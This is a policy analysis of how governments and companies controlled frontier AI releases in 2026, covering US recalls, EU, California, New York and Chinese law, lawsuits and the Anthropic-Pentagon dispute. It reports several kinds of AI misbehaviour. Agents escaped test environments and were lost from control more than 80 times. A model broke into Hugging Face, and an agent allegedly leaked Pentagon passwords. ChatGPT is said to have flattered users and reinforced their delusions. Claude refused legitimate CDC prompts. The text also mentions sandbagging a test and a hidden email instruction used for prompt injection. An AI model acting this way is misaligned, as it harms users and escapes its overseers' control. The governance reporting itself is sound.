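| When the government stepped in | Three days after general release | Before any outside release |
| How | A legal order under export law | A request |
| Who lost access | Every customer | Nobody, though most had to wait |
| How long it took | 19 days from shutdown to return | 13 days from limited to general release |
| What the company said | The order was a misunderstanding | Acceptable once, but not as a habit |

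The restriction on GPT-5.6 did far less damage because no business had yet built on the model. It also shows the government's influence more clearly than the Fable 5 case does. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of attacks on Firefox and Chrome but did not produce one that worked, which put it below the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company's framework therefore did not require Critical-level safeguards during development, but OpenAI still accepted a limit it openly disliked. It had planned two more weeks of attacks on the model by human testers before general release, so it probably lost less time than the dates suggest.

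Some of Trump's allies thought the government had gone too far. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

In July the government gained a more regular say over early customers. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves chosen who could join their cybersecurity programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that their lists would need explicit government approval from then on. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

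### The unpublished framework

The June order set a deadline of 1 August for a framework to replace these improvised arrangements. The framework had to explain how a company learns whether its model is covered, how the government protects the company's secrets while it has the model, and who gets early access. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe the contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

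The next day officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and said the framework would stay private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not have secret, voluntary rules for its most important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

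There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If a company knew the test questions, it could train a model to do badly on them and so escape the designation, and foreign governments could learn which abilities American officials fear most. There is much less reason to keep the procedure secret, such as how long a review lasts and whom a company should call. The order does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone.

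Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that secrecy may discourage companies that missed the briefing from volunteering for a review they know so little about. A start-up with one strong coding model can't tell whether the model is near the threshold, or what would happen to its trade secrets if it handed the model over. OpenAI and Anthropic can ask the officials they already deal with.

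### How later models came out

Leading companies kept showing the government their models before release. Google did so with 3.5 Flash Cyber in July. In September, Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed GPT-6 Astra. He pointed out that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)).

| Model | First release | Who got it first | The US government's known part |
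|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Approved partners | US bodies could test it beforehand |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Approved testers in Daybreak, then paying users | Reviewed it before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not limited as far as is known | Asked the companies to keep them from British testers until US tests were done |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Received early access from Google |

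The request about British testers shows how far the government's expectations had grown. A senior official defended it to Politico, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The June order refers only to covered frontier models and does not mention foreign testers. Britain's institute tested Astra before its public release, so the policy did not always exclude foreign testers.

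It is harder to say how much the government changed these launches. OpenAI released Astra later than it had hoped, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* attributes the delay to the company's own pause in August. Google released Argon only to a small group the day after signing the White House Accord, citing the risk that hackers would misuse it, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google might have made the same choice without any government involvement, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April.

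### Is this an approval requirement?

Several critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said an informal one had existed since Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected the secret framework to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

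The June order did not legally create a licensing system. A company that released a powerful model without showing it to anyone first would break no federal licensing rule, and the White House could not fine it for skipping the order's 30-day period. A licensing system would also have a published standard, a deadline for an official to decide, and a way to appeal.

But a company that launches without the government's cooperation has to consider that Commerce could send another letter, and that it might lose its best product the same evening. Suing would be of little immediate help, even with a good case. Legion filed its complaint 11 days after the Fable order, and access returned before any judge had ruled. Anthropic needed its customers back within weeks, so negotiating with the government made more sense than waiting for a court to decide whether the order was legal. A recall power that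 might not survive in court can therefore still be very effective if the government is willing to use it.

The companies' behaviour mostly fits this. OpenAI accepted a limit on GPT-5.6 that its safety framework did not require. Lutnick said in September that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test models since 2024, long before anyone threatened a recall, and both sometimes hold models back for their own reasons. The evidence for pressure comes mainly from two episodes in one month.

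This can still fairly be called an approval requirement in practice for the few American companies whose models could exceed the secret cyber threshold. After what happened to Fable 5, none of them could sensibly ignore a request to wait. But the arrangement gives companies less protection than a licence usually does, because a licence means the authorities have examined and approved the product. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, then forced the model offline three days after its release. Cooperating lowers the chance of a recall, but companies receive no document that rules one out.

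The administration can fairly say that it faced a new danger and had no statute designed for it. Congress might have taken years to pass a licensing law, while officials cleared GPT-5.6 for general release in under two weeks. Informal review also lets officials change the tests as models improve. But companies must guess what officials want, and an official could favour one company over another without publishing a decision that anyone could challenge. Just Security noted early speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. If other models did have the same flaw, as the experts wrote, that suspicion is hard to dismiss. Without a published standard, the government had no easy way to disprove it.

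Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would bind officials as well as companies, but it would not reach every model. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that rival Claude Opus 4.8, and the Commerce Department cannot recall those weights by sending a letter.

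## What the law requires before and after release

The US federal government reviews frontier models under a secret framework, but the European Union, California and China have published laws that already apply to companies that release these models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws differ mainly in whether a company has to disclose something or obtain permission. A company that only has to disclose can release a model even if the disclosure alarms readers, just as a restaurant that must display its hygiene rating can open with a bad one. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. The EU does too, but its regulator can act on what it learns and order a company to withdraw a model. In China, a company needs official clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public.

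| | European Union | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the model; assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a safety framework; summarise risks from internal use, usually every three months | As in California, plus a registration statement and a share of the regulator's costs | Complete a security assessment and a filing |
| At release | Model report, under a voluntary code; public summary of training data | Transparency report | Transparency report | Show the filing number; label AI-generated content |
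| Afterwards | Monitor the model; report serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Remove illegal content, correct the model and tell the authorities |
| Who receives it | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices |
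| Can anyone forbid release? | No approval step, but the Commission can restrict a model | No | No, though the company must register first | Yes |
| Can anyone order withdrawal? | Yes, the Commission | Not under this law | Not under this law | Yes, the authorities can suspend a service |
| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and fines under other laws |

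### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must test them, including through organised attempts to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from cyberattack and report serious incidents. All of these duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights.

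The risks include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as in the American laws, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). A chatbot that cut teenagers off from their friends on a large enough scale might therefore concern the European regulator.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

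Under the code, a company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts a new model on the market. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations. The company must also explain why it finds the remaining risk acceptable, what could make that judgement wrong, and how it decided to release the model. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 working days later.

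OpenAI therefore has to give the AI Office its reasons for releasing a model, even if its chief executive approved the release against the advice of the company's own safety group. But it doesn't have to wait for the office to approve its report, or even reply, before the release. Millions of people could be using the model while officials are still reading the report.

The code also requires companies to report serious incidents after release. A company must make a first report within two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health or fundamental rights. The death of one teenager after months of conversations with a chatbot could therefore be reportable in Europe, though California's incident rules would probably not cover it.

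### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties on new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the company to fix problems and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*). It can evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so it might in principle stop a dangerous launch. To do that, it would have to know about the model early enough and have people free to examine it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with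 a 36-person team*).

A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion for Anthropic if its revenue continued at the pace of the third quarter of 2026.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 29 August, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests. One went to leading developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined for that alone.

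On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Incident reporting has a basic weakness, because a company can report only what it has noticed. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, which would make it less dependent on the companies' accounts.

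Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Act does not make this a rule. A company can describe a serious danger in its model report, argue that its safeguards are good enough, and launch. The Commission then has to decide whether to challenge that argument. By early November it was still asking questions, although Virkkunen noted that it could later open investigations.

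### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the main duties on frontier models but changed who supervises the products built from them. When the same company makes both the model and the product, the AI Office is now solely responsible for overseeing the product, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, so one regulator can look at how they work together.

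The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The rules will now apply to most of these systems from 2 December 2027, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Before putting a system on the market, providers will have to check it against legal requirements, including some meant to protect fundamental rights. This check is the closest thing in the Act to ethical review before release, and the delay gives companies longer to sell such systems without it.

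A new EU ban took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had opened an investigation into X that January, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, so in this case the specific ban came after the harm.

### California's SB 53

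California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires each of these developers to publish a safety framework that explains how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and weighs the evidence before releasing a model or using one extensively internally (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

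The developer must then follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This makes companies' safety policies more binding than when they were voluntary. But under SB 53 a company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The company can also drop a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have removed its promise to stop training, but it would have had to explain why.

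A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. The report gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A company can publish the report at the same time as the model, so nobody outside the company needs to have seen the report before release. The company can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes the kind of material removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years.

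SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The main cases are:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

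The last of these doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and caused no known damage on that scale, so it may not have been a critical safety incident. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also seems to see a gap in the law.

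When an incident does qualify, the company has 15 days from discovering it to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

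Supporters of SB 53 accept that it is only a start. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, argues that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later laws will need. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports starting with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026), however, finds only partial or vague agreement between the law and ten principles for governing AI, and questions whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

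The Carnegie argument is a persuasive reason to pass SB 53 first, but it doesn't answer Stanford's question. Evidence collected this year may produce a better law in 2028, but until then the state can't use SB 53 to hold back a model it fears is dangerous. The penalties also give companies little reason for caution. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

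The computing threshold may also become outdated quickly. A company that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations could release it without being covered by the law. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act much closer to California's law (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and they have similar rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports.

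The biggest difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the company determines an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second test would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its significance only in July. If New York's law had been in force and the events had met its definition of an incident, the state could have argued that the company knew enough well before July.

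New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether a model is safe. Although the rule resembles a licence, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) includes no step for official approval. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of any costs it owes.

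Registration does let the state know whom to contact. DIGIT, the office that runs the system, opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and companies must register by 1 January, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT can also write further reporting rules without a new law. A research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the centre finds a framework inadequate, DIGIT can cite that finding to the company, but the act gives DIGIT no power to stop a launch. Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect on 1 January and adds independent audits.

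### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services open to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies that use a model only internally or offer it only to people abroad. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots.

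The official word means "filing", but the procedure works more like a licence. The company tests its model, or hires someone to test it, then sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there review the documents and may test the model themselves before passing the case to the national regulator. The company can open the service to the public once it clears this process. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after receiving clearance.

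In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that sets out what the company must test. The document, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks. Some are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the country's image or undermining national unity. Others are discrimination, breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets and damage to people's physical or mental health.

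To check the model's answers, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

A model that refused every political question would still fail, because it may refuse no more than 5% of a further set of questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The developer therefore has to train the model to discuss politics in a way the authorities accept, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

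Clearance usually takes months. The rules for a related procedure, algorithm filing, give the regulator 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but a company may have to correct its model and try again. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said officials had come to its office to test the model. The model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so staff asked other companies what to change, and it passed on the second attempt. By the end of 2024 the regulator had cleared 302 services, 238 of them that year, so the system delays companies but doesn't keep most of them out of the market.

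After launch, a company that finds illegal content must stop the model from producing it, remove it, retrain the model if necessary and report to the authorities. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious.

China's list includes several everyday harms that SB 53 does not cover, and companies must test for them before release. In that respect, it is closer to ethical review than anything in the American laws. But the questions test one answer at a time, so they would not detect a chatbot making a teenager lonelier over several months. The same officials also use this procedure to decide whether a model discusses the government acceptably, so China's power to forbid release is used both to protect users and to suppress criticism.

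### Eight states sue over ChatGPT

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do little for individuals harmed by a chatbot. State attorneys general have turned to older laws against misleading consumers. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had filed the first such suit in June.

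The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, including for children, while designing it to be so agreeable that users would trust it. They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that some complaints also accuse the company of collecting children's personal information without adequate safeguards. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "hurting kids" and lying to Iowans.

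According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, which people already use. They are also seeking civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. Some want the company to delete children's data.

One demand in eight US states' lawsuit against OpenAI would bar the company from developing AI that can improve itself unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). If a court agreed, OpenAI would need something close to permission to develop such models, and a judge would have to decide whether it had met the condition. There is no accepted test for alignment, so the company might struggle to prove that even a well-behaved model is aligned. A judge may also hesitate to restrict research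 on future models in a case about how a company sold a chatbot.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. OpenAI also offered to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The suits are at an early stage, and the states have yet to prove their allegations in court.

### California sues over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

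The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. Neither law was written for AI. Unlike the eight states' suits, this one concerns what OpenAI did before any release. A company can evidently be sued over a model it has never offered to a customer, though in this case the suit came only after the model had attacked someone.

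Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to test models. The state is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. Even so, an order to rebuild its testing systems would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

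Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the break-in. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Other companies' models have broken into outside systems during tests, so his complaint has some basis. It also raises a difficulty for laws that rely on disclosure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but the number now appears in the case against the company. A competitor reading the lawsuit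 might conclude that it is safer to look less carefully for such incidents, or to tell the state less about them.

Compulsory reporting partly addresses this, because a company that hides an incident also risks a penalty. But in California the penalty is at most $1 million, and it applies only if the incident meets the narrow definition in SB 53. A company that expects a lawsuit to cost more than that has a financial reason not to report the incident.

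## Who controls a model once others are using it

The states suing OpenAI hold the developer responsible for what its models did. But once other people are using a model, the developer may be unable to see or stop what they do with it, depending mostly on where the model runs. Usually it runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. Some organisations instead license a copy and run it on their own systems or a contractor's. With open weights, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download.

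| | Developer's servers | Licensed copy inside another organisation | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the permitted uses? | The developer; deployers can add stricter rules | The two parties, in their contract | The publisher, in a licence it can rarely enforce |
| Who can see misuse? | The developer, and the deployer within its own product | The organisation running the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
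| Who can switch it off? | The developer for everyone; the deployer for its own product | The organisation running the copy | Each user, for their own copy only |
| Who answers for harm? | The deployer to its customers; perhaps the developer too, if suits like the states' succeed | Mainly the organisation, depending on the contract | Mainly the user, if anyone can identify them |

### Access through the developer's servers

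A developer has the most control over a model that runs on its own servers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it in real time, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. A bank that builds on Claude can add restrictions for its staff but cannot permit anything the policy forbids.

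The developer sees the text of a request but often not the situation behind it. If a landlord asks for a polite letter turning down a prospective tenant, the letter looks the same whether the reason is a bad reference or the tenant's race.

The developer's rules can also be too strict for a legitimate user. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts from the agency's staff. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix this.

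The deployer is generally accountable to its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

### From a tested model to an untested system

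A developer tests a model before knowing most of the jobs customers will give it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites Goemans and colleagues, who argue that governing models alone is not enough because many gains in ability now come from outside the model, through extra computing time for each answer, the software around the model, and the resources people connect to it.

Suppose a hospital gives a model access to patient records, the appointment calendar and outgoing email, and asks it to manage bookings. The developer may have shown that the model refuses to help build a weapon, but it has not tested whether the model will cancel the wrong scan when two patients share a name. Combining tools also creates new dangers. If a stranger hides an instruction in an email, a model that can only read email can do little harm by following it, but one that can also send records might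 leak them.

Only the hospital can check most of this. Before it lets the model near real patients, it should find out:

- how accurately the model handles the hospital's own cases, including the odd ones
- what the model can read, change and send, and whether the job requires all of that
- which actions need a person's approval, and whether the software really waits for it
- whether the records would let someone reconstruct a mistake
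- how staff would stop the system and manage bookings without it

It would have to repeat these checks whenever it added a tool or the supplier replaced the model. It should also consider patients who find the system hard to use, since the developer doesn't know who those patients are.

Governments increasingly expect deployers to do this work. Wang finds that guidance from Singapore and from America's NIST puts much of the responsibility on the organisations using AI, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require deployers to organise human oversight and keep logs. Public bodies can also set conditions when they buy AI. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for US federal agencies, has written a contract clause for language-model suppliers that applies to new solicitations from 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*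 (2026), the clause covers data protection, cybersecurity reporting, subcontractors and the system's performance. An agency that uses a model to sort benefit claims would still need to test whether the model sorts them fairly.

Many deployers do not know enough about their own systems to make such checks. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. WIRED reported in October 2026 that a contractor at the consultancy Accenture had connected a personal Claude agent to a Pentagon computing environment for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent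 to Pentagon System* (2026).

### Should the deployer have the final say?

Wang thinks developers should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, because they see the evidence first, but deployers should decide whether a model may take a particular action. If an agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, the developer can't tell whether the firm is an approved recipient. If an agent changes a setting in a payment system, the developer sees only one command, while the deployer knows whether a mistake would stop its sales. The deployer will also have to explain the result to its customers and regulators. Wang warns that a developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

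The paper recommends a system called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. Each important action gets its own record of whether the rules allowed it, what the agent assumed, who approved it and what happened. The company keeps these records even if it changes its model supplier. Wang acknowledges that the paper is closer to this system than to most alternatives, which may bias the comparison in the system's favour.

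For ordinary office work, I would expect few developers to disagree, since none of them wants to approve every file transfer at every bank.

The argument is weaker where the consequences fall on someone other than the deployer. An employer that uses a model to reject job applicants takes some legal risk, but the applicants lose more, and they have no say under Wang's scheme. With a consumer chatbot, there is often no deployer between the developer and a user such as a lonely teenager, so the developer has to do the deployer's job as well.

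The evidence is also thin. The surveys Wang cites show that companies are held responsible for systems they don't control, but not that giving them more authority would reduce harm. Wang also wants both sides to have a say when a model's dangers and the deployer's circumstances both matter, but doesn't explain who prevails if they disagree, which was the issue in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

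### The Pentagon's copy of Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude, in March 2025. Anthropic supplied the model but could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for use.

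Anthropic could therefore set limits only by training the model before handing it over and through the contract. The contract allowed more than the commercial policy did, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

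Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon could reasonably object, because a commander under attack may not have time to call a supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was treating Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Dario Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

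Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

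On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would train Claude not to do things the Pentagon considered necessary.

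The majority had a point about the technology, since a developer shapes a model's behaviour before delivery even if it can't change it afterwards, but this is true of every developer. Anthropic argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

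The Pentagon can now keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case.

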